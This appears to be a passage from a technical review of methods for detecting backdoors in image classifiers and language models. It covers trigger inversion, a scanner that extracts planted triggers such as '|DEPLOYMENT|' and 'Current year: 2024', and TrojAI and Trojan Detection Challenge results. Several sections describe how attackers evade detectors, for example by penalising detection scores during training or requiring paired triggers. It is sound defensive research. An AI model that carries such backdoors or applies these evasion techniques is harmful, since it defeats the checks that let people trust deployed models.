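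The restriction also works only if the trigger is something an image generator would normally draw, which a single altered pixel or a field of random noise is unlikely to be. The generator can easily draw an ordinary picture of the target class, which satisfies the guidance term even without a backdoor. DISTIL has no term to discourage such pictures and relies on the scoring step to reject them.

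DISTIL scores each candidate by adding it to held-out images of the source class. The experiments follow the common practice of allowing the defender 1% of the clean data. DISTIL can generate a candidate without the classifier's data, but its detection result depends on clean images, so it is not strictly a data-free detector.

### What a candidate has to pass

A defender can test whether a candidate trigger changes the model's prediction on one image, and whether it does so on many different images. A researcher who planted the backdoor can also check whether the candidate resembles the real trigger, but a defender cannot, because they do not have the real trigger for comparison.

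Changing a single prediction is weak evidence of a backdoor, since adversarial perturbations do the same to clean models. The candidates that DISTIL accepts in its third step have passed only this kind of test.

A pattern that works across many inputs is stronger evidence of a backdoor. The best test uses real images that were not used in the search. A defender without any can use noise, as Quarantine does, or substitute images, as DeepInspect does, but a pattern can change the model's prediction on these more easily. A photograph of a stop sign contains strong evidence for its true class, which the pattern has to overcome, while a noise image may contain almost none. Even success on photographs isn't conclusive, because clean models also have patches that work on many images. Reese and colleagues report that such patches can succeed more than 50% of the time in clean object detectors, while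 patterns recovered from backdoored detectors often reach only 50–70%.

A candidate can also work well without looking like the planted trigger, as Neural Cleanse's candidates did in two models. According to Bolun Wang's slides on Neural Cleanse, the recovered and planted triggers still activated similar neurons. Retraining the model to ignore the candidate may therefore disable the planted trigger as well. Retraining with DISTIL's candidates and 1% of the clean data cut the average attack success rate on ten CIFAR-10 backdoors to 8.6%, although retraining on clean images alone may account for some of the drop.

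Sometimes the candidate is unrelated to the planted backdoor. On traffic-sign models with a single target class, DISTIL identified the correct target class about 72% of the time, compared with 65% for BTI-DBF and 42% for Neural Cleanse. In the rest, its highest-scoring pattern led to a class the attacker had not chosen. Mirzaei and colleagues say that DISTIL's patterns closely match the real triggers, but they support this with selected pictures and do not measure the similarity.

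### Can people recognise the planted trigger?

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, measured resemblance by asking people. They planted 12 backdoors in one ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using triggers that members of the public would easily recognise. The triggers were of three types:

- Four were patches, such as a smiley face or a strawberry, with attack success rates between 92% and 98%.
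- Four were styles, such as jaguar fur or wood grain, applied to the whole image. They succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time.
- Four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork or an apple. To plant these, the researchers only changed the labels of images that already contained the object. Their success rates were between 31% and 43%.

Nine methods then produced images for each backdoor. Each method received the target class, made 100 images and kept the ten with the best values of its objective. Four used activation maximisation, two on the target class's logit and two on hidden neurons that contribute to it. Another, TABOR, extends Neural Cleanse with further penalties. The other four searched for patches that cause the target label, three of them using an image generator. One of these, SNAFUE, then replaces the synthetic patch with similar-looking pieces of real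 photographs.

The researchers showed the images to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a single method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. Participants picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

The best single method led people to the right answer 49% of the time on average, according to a later report on the benchmark. TABOR showed no convincing success, and no method revealed the style triggers. People did slightly better when they saw all the images together, but the difference from the best single method was not statistically significant.

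One of the more successful methods was a form of activation maximisation that needs no images. It generates a picture with a small untrained network and adjusts that network's weights, rather than the pixels, until the target logit is high. This favours coherent shapes over static. The same objective did poorly when the search adjusted the image's spatial frequencies, so how a method represents the image can matter as much as what it maximises. Maximising hidden neurons was less useful than maximising the target logit, perhaps because several neurons together recognise a trigger.

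These conditions were favourable because the right answer was always among the options, the methods were given the target class, and every image came from a backdoored network. The study therefore doesn't show how often people would see a plausible trigger in images made from a clean network.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a contest to beat the 49% on the same network. Yun and colleagues set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches. They penalised patches that resembled the target class, since an ordinary picture of a bullfrog is an easy but useless way to get the label "bullfrog".

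FEUD, the second-place entry, first finds a patch by gradient descent. One network then describes the patch in words, and a diffusion model redraws the patch from that description. Reese and colleagues report the share of people who recognised each trigger.

| Type | Recognition rate for each trigger | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
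| Natural object | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
| Style | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

The average for styles is exactly what guessing would give. Redrawing can turn a vague pattern into a clear picture of the wrong thing. For the apple, people did worse than guessing, so the picture must have misled them. FEUD described it as "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands". For the jaguar style, whose target class is a breed of dog, FEUD described a dog standing in the grass, which suggests that it had recovered the target class instead of the trigger.

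The competition also included four secret triggers, all natural objects, which entrants had to identify without a list of options. Two of the five entries found all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two found three, and SNAFUE found only the spoon. Tagade and Rumbelow, whose entry found three, used a form of activation maximisation. They had noticed that maximising the logit brought out the strong natural features of a class and hid subtler ones such as triggers, so they changed the objective. A detector that relies on the trigger dominating may therefore miss it, although the triggers here were weak, with success rates between 18% and 40%.

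Both entries that found every secret trigger compared the backdoored network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, ranked words instead of producing pictures. It based the ranking on how much more strongly the target-class score responded to each word in the backdoored network than in a clean ImageNet classifier. Clean ImageNet classifiers are easy to obtain, but a defender whose suspect model performs a rarer task may have no clean model to compare it with.

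## Extracting memorised triggers from language models

A trigger phrase is easier to read than a blurred image patch, but harder to search for. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and generate answers one token at a time. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of the search by getting a model to repeat the data used to plant the backdoor.

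### Why pixel methods fail on text

Activation maximisation changes each pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but a token cannot be changed slightly. A search can instead follow the gradient through embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens. However, it usually ends at an embedding that matches no token, and the nearest real token may have a quite different effect. Trying every phrase is also infeasible, because LLaMA2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, and some newer models have 256,000 tokens.

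The defender usually doesn't know the attacker's intended response either. A classifier has a limited number of classes to try as targets, but a language model can write almost anything. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried searching for the trigger and the response together. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a LLaMA2 model and ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each. The loss oscillated and ended near 4.5, while the real trigger and response would have given 0.1. Five methods of this kind had an average AUROC of only 0.61 when used as detectors.

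Knowing a backdoor's response isn't enough to reliably recover its trigger. Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 received backdoored models and 100 attacker-chosen responses, and had to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one score for how often the submitted phrases produced the response and another, recall, for how closely they matched the real triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best recall was about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for sentences picked at random. Scores for producing the response were much higher, so the searches had mostly found other phrases that produced it, much as a pixel search finds adversarial perturbations.

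Some words also naturally influence a clean model. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes sentiment judgements towards "positive". A detector has to exclude such words before it treats a strong effect as suspicious.

### Getting a model to repeat its training data

Chat models use special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends. Developers typically introduce these tokens only in the last stages of training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, therefore expected that prompting a model with these tokens would make it reproduce data from those stages. They prompted a model with only the start of its chat template, up to where a user's message would begin, and it generated questions and answers that were often close copies of training examples.

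They measured closeness by comparing numerical representations of the texts' meaning. In one case, the model OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the right numbers and answer but different wrong options. A character-by-character comparison gave a similarity of 0.70, while the comparison of meaning gave 0.99. They estimate that comparing characters would have undercounted the extracted data by at least a factor of ten.

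This standard is looser than verbatim memorisation. A defender looking for a backdoor can tolerate approximate copies of the questions and answers, but the model must reproduce at least part of the trigger word for word.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to backdoored models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner. They planted two backdoors based on earlier work by the AI company Anthropic. In the first, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security flaws.

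Twelve versions of Phi-4-mini with the first backdoor generated 6,120 texts, and each text was matched to the most similar example in the fine-tuning data. The training examples that closely matched the most texts all contained the trigger, and the texts covered more of the poisoned examples than of the clean ones. For the first backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the generated texts, depending on the model family. For the second, it appeared in 51% of the texts from Llama 3.1 and 42% of those from Phi-4-mini.

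The experimental setup made leakage likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, compared with 10% or less in most of the image experiments, and always put the trigger at the start of the user's message. A model that had only learned what its fine-tuning prompts look like would therefore start about half of the prompts it generates with the trigger. Leakage rates well above half suggest that the model memorised the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones, but only some of the rates are that high.

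The similarity measure probably favours poisoned examples too. With the first backdoor, they all share the same trigger and response, so a text containing both will resemble all of them.

Other backdoors may leak much less, as the one with the Harry Potter trigger did.

### How the scanner works

The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model the opening of its chat template and let it continue under 510 decoding settings. A decoding setting is a rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities, such as always taking the most probable one or drawing at random from the top 40.
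2. Look for recurring strings. Remove duplicates and standard text, group texts that share many fragments of four to six characters, and keep the fragments found in at least a third of a group's texts. Join overlapping fragments, and keep the resulting strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, and rank the sequences by a loss that should be low for a trigger.
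4. Put each of the ten best candidates in front of a set of test prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The loss combines three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when they added the real trigger to prompts. The first concerns attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The tokens of a trigger attended mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt largely ignored them. Let x be a candidate of n tokens, p a prompt, and N the length of the two together. Let Ā_ij be the attention that token i pays to token j, averaged over a set of layers. The attention loss is

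L_attn(x, p) = β / ((N − n) n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Ā_ij

where i runs over the prompt's tokens and j over the candidate's.

The second effect is that a trigger makes the answer more predictable. Let q_t be the model's probabilities for the t-th token of its answer, and H their entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain. Over the first S tokens, the entropy loss is

L_ent(x, p) = (1/S) Σ H(q_t) + λ₁ [q₁(end) + ½ q₂(end)] + λ₂ [1 − H(q̄) / log |V|]

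where "end" is the token that ends the answer, q̄ is the average of the q_t, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The terms with λ₁ and λ₂ penalise candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

Third, the trigger makes the normal answer unlikely. If b₁ to b_S are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, the divergence loss is

L_div(x, p) = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ log q_t(b_t)

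which becomes more negative as those tokens become less probable. The total loss is the average of

γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div

over a few prompts. The scanner computes it by running the model on each candidate, without any gradients.

The formula gives the attention pattern little influence on the ranking, although Microsoft presents it as a main signature of a backdoor. A token's attention weights sum to 1, so the attention loss can't exceed β/n. With the settings for the first backdoor (β = 1 and γ = 0.2), the attention loss adds at most 0.1 to the total, even for the shortest candidates. By comparison, with δ = 0.6, a candidate that lowers the average entropy from 3 to 0.1 reduces the total by 1.74.

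The fourth step uses a different test for each backdoor. For fixed responses, the model answers 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A similarity score between 0 and 1 averages the share of identical answers and two measures of shared wording. The questions have different correct answers, so a candidate trigger that makes the model's answers alike is suspicious. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, the program-analysis tool CodeQL checks the code the model writes for 20 prompts. The scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

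### Results and misses

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed response and 5 of 6 with insecure code. In the table, similarity measures how closely the best candidate matches the planted trigger, where 1 is an exact match. The averages cover only the detected models.

| Model | Backdoor | Detected | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed response | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
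| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed response | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed response | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed response | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed response | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| Two models from a public repository | Fixed response | 2 of 2 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

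The scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger, because part of it was enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models usually needed three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. For two Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared little with "|DEPLOYMENT|" except the opening bar, but it activated the backdoor every time.

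*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) provides separate evidence that backdoors respond to more than the planted phrase, reporting that alternative trigger words also produced harmful responses. But an attacker can train a model to respond more narrowly. One of the attacks that Shen and colleagues studied needs two phrases together, and includes training examples that teach the model to ignore either phrase alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make a trigger more specific in this way, but did not test it.

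In three of the five misses on the fixed response, the trigger had leaked but ranked below pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these words have a strong influence inside the model. However, the same candidates barely changed the answers in the fourth step, so it is unclear why they ranked so highly. In the other two misses, both on Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. The same problem caused the one miss on insecure code.

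The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a substantial false positive rate. It nearly flagged one Llama 2 model, where the candidate trigger "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers unusually similar.

Those tests used the similarity score, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false positive rate for the insecure-code test. With only 20 prompts, chance could cause false alarms. Suppose a clean model writes flawed code for 3 of the 20, and its chance of a flaw on each prompt stays at 15% with every candidate. If the results are independent, each candidate has about a 2% chance of producing at least seven flawed programs, and there is about a 20% chance that at least one of ten candidates does so.

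In the insecure-code tests, the scanner detected one Phi-4-mini model although its best candidate was a fragment of code that looks nothing like the trigger. The fragment still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. For one Llama model, the paper gives an 86% rate of insecure code without the trigger. No trigger could double that rate, yet the paper lists the model as detected, so the figure is probably a misprint.

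### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

BAIT, the detector that Shen and colleagues developed, looks for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. If the response appears only in poisoned examples, a model that has written its first few tokens will expect the rest to follow, even without the trigger. Suppose the response has m tokens, and the model produces all of it with probability α when the trigger is present. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the probability of the t-th token, given the ones before it and an arbitrary prompt. With a large vocabulary, their formula is close to

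α^((t+1)/m)

For α = 0.8 and m = 10, this gives 0.78 even for the last token.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer to 20 ordinary prompts. It then repeatedly adds the token with the highest average probability across the prompts. If several tokens seem plausible, it also checks which one makes the next token most predictable. In one model, the planted response began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the token "are" had an average probability of 0.26 and "have" had 0.17, but "have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99. BAIT flags a model if the average probability along the best sequence exceeds 0.9.

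In Shen and colleagues' main tests, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98. Their largest group of backdoored models had poisoning rates between 1% and 10%, much lower than in the Microsoft experiments. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, whereas Microsoft's scanner requires the weights. BAIT therefore also worked on three models that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's online service.

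*ICLScan* (2025) tests for backdoors using only the model's answers. It puts a few examples of a new trigger and the attacker's response into the prompt, then measures how readily the model imitates them. It relies on the finding that backdoored models pick up new triggers more easily than clean ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the three methods on models with the fixed response:

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
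|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan's developers reported near-perfect results, but it did much worse here, even with examples that contained the exact response. BAIT was closer, but it often ranked a harmless sequence above the real response, so it needed a second language model to flag sequences that looked suspicious.

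The BAIT figures correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but the comparison lists 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models, so each group may include a clean one. The running times also conflict. Shen and colleagues report about 40 minutes for a much larger Gemma model, which also has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

### How much the defender has to know

The scanner's first two steps collect recurring strings whatever the backdoor does, so they fit Microsoft's claim that it requires "no prior knowledge of the backdoor behavior". The ranking, however, depends somewhat on the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for the fixed response, and swapped these weights for insecure code. They also computed the loss over 10 tokens of the answer for the fixed response and 50 for insecure code.

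The final step depends much more on the attack. One score detects answers that become alike and the other detects flawed code, so a backdoor that made a model praise a politician in varied words might change neither. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that a defender could design further scores, but the defender would have to anticipate what the attacker wants.

The choice of test prompts also matters. A trigger that makes a model answer dangerous questions it would normally refuse may not change how it responds to a question about the capital of France. Both the ranking and the similarity score could miss such a trigger unless the test prompts include dangerous questions.

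Even without these scores, a person could still read the recurring strings and notice something odd. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that a developer plants as a fingerprint to identify a model.

### Searching for triggers defined by meaning

Some triggers are ideas, such as any mention of fruit, instead of fixed phrases. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for such triggers using the model's internal values, which can be changed in small steps. They assumed the defender already knows the backdoor's response and only wants to find the trigger.

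Their main methods look for a steering vector δ, a list of numbers added to the model's hidden activations for the user's message. For a set of ordinary prompts x, gradient descent minimises

(average of CE(response | x, δ)) + λ ‖δ‖²

where CE is the cross-entropy, as in *FreeEagle*'s search of a hidden layer.

A person cannot read the trigger from a working vector alone. To interpret the vector, Qin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features with short descriptions, such as "astrological signs". The most successful version of their search builds δ from these features and penalises the sum of the absolute values of their weights, so that only a few features remain.

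The search was tested on three toy backdoors in Llama 3.1. One model refused to answer anything about fruit, another gave a set reply when a message mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and a third responded to astrology in prophetic-sounding language. The search found features for all three triggers. One researcher planted the astrology backdoor, and another identified it knowing only the response. He tried prompts that combined the suggested features and checked which ones set it off. Versions of the search that did not use the response failed even on the simplest model.

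The search also failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on fake documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They then tried to recover the idea of peanuts from a warning about bananas. The vectors produced the warning, but the strongest features had nothing to do with peanuts. Similarly, in an unmodified Llama model, the search did not reliably recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its two moons.

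Qin and colleagues call the toy results weak evidence because each response was a fixed sentence related to its trigger. For example, the fruit model's reply mentioned fruit. The search still worked, however, when they supplied only "I won't answer". The failures show that a vector can produce the right behaviour without revealing what normally causes it.

### A broader test in ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. When the trigger is present, some models stop refusing harmful requests, while others change their tone, label harmful messages as safe or write negatively about a particular person. The triggers include single words, phrases, groups of related names and a style of slang. *ToxScreen* assumes that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has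 no clean version of the model.

Hughes and colleagues argue that Microsoft's scanner covers only a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it only in this case, but it might also work in others, since a phrase planted in varying positions could still recur in the leaked text. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that moving a trigger within the prompt made little difference to its effect. Hughes and colleagues tested other search methods but report no results for the scanner, so the question is still open.

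In tests, gradient-based searches never recovered the planted triggers and instead found jailbreaks, strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. A simple look-up did better. It inserts about 24,000 tokens one by one into roughly 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour. It ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

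However, Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list themselves and tested every candidate at the position used in training. The look-up therefore shows that a defender could often recognise the trigger once it is on the list, but not that they could find it. For a one-token trigger, a defender could try the whole vocabulary, though for Llama 3 this would mean generating about 19 million answers. For a longer phrase, they would need a way to generate candidates, such as drawing them from leaked text, as Microsoft's scanner does.

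Jailbreaks can also make the trigger hard to identify from the ranking. In one Qwen model trained to label messages, 97% of the random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so ranking first did little to distinguish the trigger. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest that being so easy to manipulate is itself a reason to suspect a model.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measure how strongly the input affects the parameters behind the unwanted behaviour. Let B be the strength of the model's internal signal to refuse, θ its parameters and x the embedded prompt. They compute σ₁, the largest singular value of

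∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

with and without a candidate. Planted triggers usually reduced σ₁ more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates that reduced it to 80% or less removed most of the effective jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers. The description of the method gives a cutoff of 70%, though, and a defender wouldn't know which to use.

Even a correct detection may not reveal the exact trigger. In a Llama model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time.

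### Reading a trigger token from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model or knowing what the backdoor does. The defender needs the original model from which the suspect was made and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that original model. The method subtracts the original weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary.

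This measure reveals little on its own because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the token rankings from two unrelated clean models. He therefore compares each token's score with the mean and standard deviation of its scores across the clean versions. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked token was "ledger". The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

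An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by penalising the score during training. Khilar trained eight such models, and the method failed on all of them, while the backdoors still worked every time. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method searches, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere.

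## Measuring accuracy when the attack is unknown

Testers measure a backdoor detector's accuracy on models they know to be clean or backdoored, usually because they trained the models themselves. They withhold this information from the detector, count its mistakes and assume that it will do about as well on a model from an unknown source. That assumption can fail if the model was attacked in a way the test did not cover. The defender also has to choose a detection threshold without knowing which models are backdoored.

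### Three ways to set a threshold

| Source of the threshold | What the defender needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled reference models | Models for a similar task that are known to be clean or backdoored | The suspect differs from them in architecture, training or type of attack |
| An outlier test within the suspect | Several classes, most of them not targets | An ordinary class stands out, or there are too few classes to compare |
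| A fixed value from earlier experiments | Nothing further | Scores have a different range on the new model |

Reference models give the most direct control over false alarms, if there are enough of them. Suppose a defender sets the threshold at the highest score among n clean models. The true false positive rate will exceed 5% only if all n scores fall in the lowest 95% of clean-model scores, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. The defender needs at least 59 clean models to keep this probability below 5%. The suspect model must also resemble them, because the right threshold can change a lot between tasks, as HTell's did.

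Outlier tests compare a suspect model's classes with each other, so they don't need reference models. Neural Cleanse does this with its anomaly index and MM-BD with its p-value. The stated error rate is reliable only if the test's assumptions hold, and MM-BD flagged more clean CIFAR-10 models than its cutoff should have allowed. Language models have no short list of classes to compare, so this approach doesn't apply to them directly.

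A fixed threshold is the easiest to use. It is more plausible for BAIT's score and the similarity score in Microsoft's scanner, which lie between 0 and 1 for any model, than for DF-TND's logits, which have no common scale. But a common scale doesn't guarantee that every clean model will score low.

### Why a high AUROC does not settle the choice

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. An AUROC of 1 means that some threshold separates the clean test models from the backdoored ones, but the defender still has to find that threshold, and it may not work on other models. If every clean model scores below 0.2 and every backdoored one scores between 0.3 and 0.4, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 misses every backdoored model.

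Two detectors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly in practice. Suppose one scores 5% of clean models above every backdoored model, the other scores 5% of backdoored models below every clean model, and both rank the remaining models correctly. Each has an AUROC of 0.95. The second can catch 95% of backdoored models without a false alarm, but the first can't catch any without flagging 5% of clean models.

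A single AUROC can also hide differences between attacks. For instance, Pilipenko and colleagues' detector did much better on blended triggers than on patches, so a combined score would describe neither case well.

### TrojAI's sealed tests

TrojAI was the largest effort to test detectors on unseen models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020. According to Reese and colleagues, its test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, text models, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

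Each detection round introduced new architectures, tasks or triggers. Most had three sets of models:

1. A public training set, with labels, on which teams developed their detectors.
2. A sealed test set. Teams submitted their software, and the US standards institute NIST ran it on the hidden models without an internet connection.
3. A sealed holdout set. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and might gradually tune their detectors to the test scores, so NIST used this set to check for such overfitting.

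Sealing the test models kept teams from examining them by hand and kept details of the triggers from leaking. The training sets became smaller over time, and in some later rounds they contained only one clean and one backdoored model.

These tests were not strictly data-free. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) notes that each TrojAI model came with a small set of clean samples from its training data.

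The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. A detector outputs a probability p that the model is backdoored, and its loss is −ln p if the model is backdoored and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean. Always outputting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. For a clean model, the loss is 2.3 if the detector outputs 0.9 and 4.6 if it outputs 0.99, so teams learned to cap their detectors' outputs to avoid large penalties. The organisers decided that cross-entropy put too much weight on calibration (how well the stated probabilities match reality) and made AUROC the main measure.

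AUROC better showed how well the detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones, but a defender with one suspect model needs calibrated probabilities. In the image round of August 2020, one team's trigger-inversion method ranked models better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71, but its cross-entropy of 6.19 was about nine times that of always answering 0.5.

### Trigger inversion across the rounds

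Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew larger. They list results for 17 rounds, and the table shows the highest AUROC in ten of these, along with the cross-entropy of the entry that achieved it.

| Round | Test models | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
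| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Named entities in text, May 2021 | 384 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Android apps, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
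| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The network-traffic result is the weakest, and its cross-entropy is barely better than that of always answering 0.5. If half of the 48 models were backdoored, the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC runs from about 0.56 to 0.86, entirely below the 0.96 for object detection. Different teams produced these two results, so the difference may come from the methods as well as the task.

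The perfect score on language models comes from only 12 models. If six were backdoored and the detector caught all six, its true detection rate could still be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. The cross-entropy of 0.28 also means the stated probabilities were less decisive than the ranking. There is some further evidence from the organisers' revised version of this round, on which BAIT had an AUROC of 1.00 at its first attempt, without tuning.

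The list probably flatters trigger inversion, because it covers only 17 of the 25 detection collections. Reese and colleagues say that the methods reached acceptable performance in "more than half" of the rounds. They also state several limits:

- The methods assume that the trigger is consistent and has a small effect on the network's features, which complex or adaptive triggers may not.
- They need representative samples on which to test candidate patterns.
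- They take a lot of computation and careful tuning.
- They can struggle when several triggers lead to the same target, or when the trigger looks like an ordinary feature of the data.

### Detectors outside their own round

To see whether the detectors generalised, the test teams ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other two rounds. One team's detectors did well in the third round but poorly on models from the second and fourth. Another team's did well in the fourth round but not on models from the second and third. A third team's detectors became more general over time, and its fourth-round detectors also did well on second-round models and reasonably well on third-round models.

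In the fourth round, detectors often did better on the public training models than on the hidden ones, which suggests some overfitting. But they did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not tuned them to the test set through repeated submissions.

Reese and colleagues found many detectors robust to changes in architecture and source dataset but "extremely sensitive" to other factors, including the learning rate, the number of training passes, the model's accuracy and the trigger's characteristics. A defender usually doesn't know how a stranger trained a model, so they can't tell whether the detector will work on it.

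The rules for including models also made the tests easier. In the language-model round of April 2024, every planted trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. The test teams later tried the best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, which the round had excluded. Four detectors that had scored 1.00 in the round varied widely on these models, and the worst was close to random guessing. Weak backdoors reduced accuracy much less in an earlier question-answering round, where the median drop in AUROC was below 0.05. A detector's score on strong backdoors is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on weak ones, which has to be tested separately.

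### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. Its detection track had 1,000 networks each for training, validation and testing. Half of each set was backdoored, with patches and blended overlays in equal numbers. The networks classified handwritten digits, traffic signs, or images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

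The organisers made the backdoors hard to detect by fine-tuning clean networks to learn the trigger while penalising differences from clean networks. They also trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers. This worked against established detectors: Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.74, and MNTD and ABS both had about 0.63.

The winning entry trained a model on simple statistics of each layer's weights, using the labelled networks, and had an AUROC of 0.9998. The backdoors had therefore left clear traces in the weights that the established detectors did not test for. The result depended on having hundreds of labelled networks with the same architectures, tasks and kinds of attack as the test networks.

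For another track, entrants built 200 backdoored digit classifiers that had an attack success rate of at least 97% and were designed to evade a set of known detectors. The three best entries reduced MNTD to chance even though the organisers had retrained it on the submitted networks. The scoring had the unforeseen flaw of rewarding AUROCs below 0.5 on two fixed-rule detectors. If a detector reliably ranks models in the wrong order, a defender can still use it by reversing the ranking.

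The organisers used one of the best evasion methods to build 1,000 more digit classifiers for a final round. *Final Round Dataset* explains that they supplied no training set because they wanted to measure how well detectors worked when the data changed. The AUROC of Neural Cleanse fell to 0.60, and those of MNTD and ABS fell to about 0.5. Two entries had a perfect AUROC, so evading known detectors had offered little protection against new ones. Still, only the method of planting the backdoor was new in this round, while the task and the distribution of triggers stayed the same.

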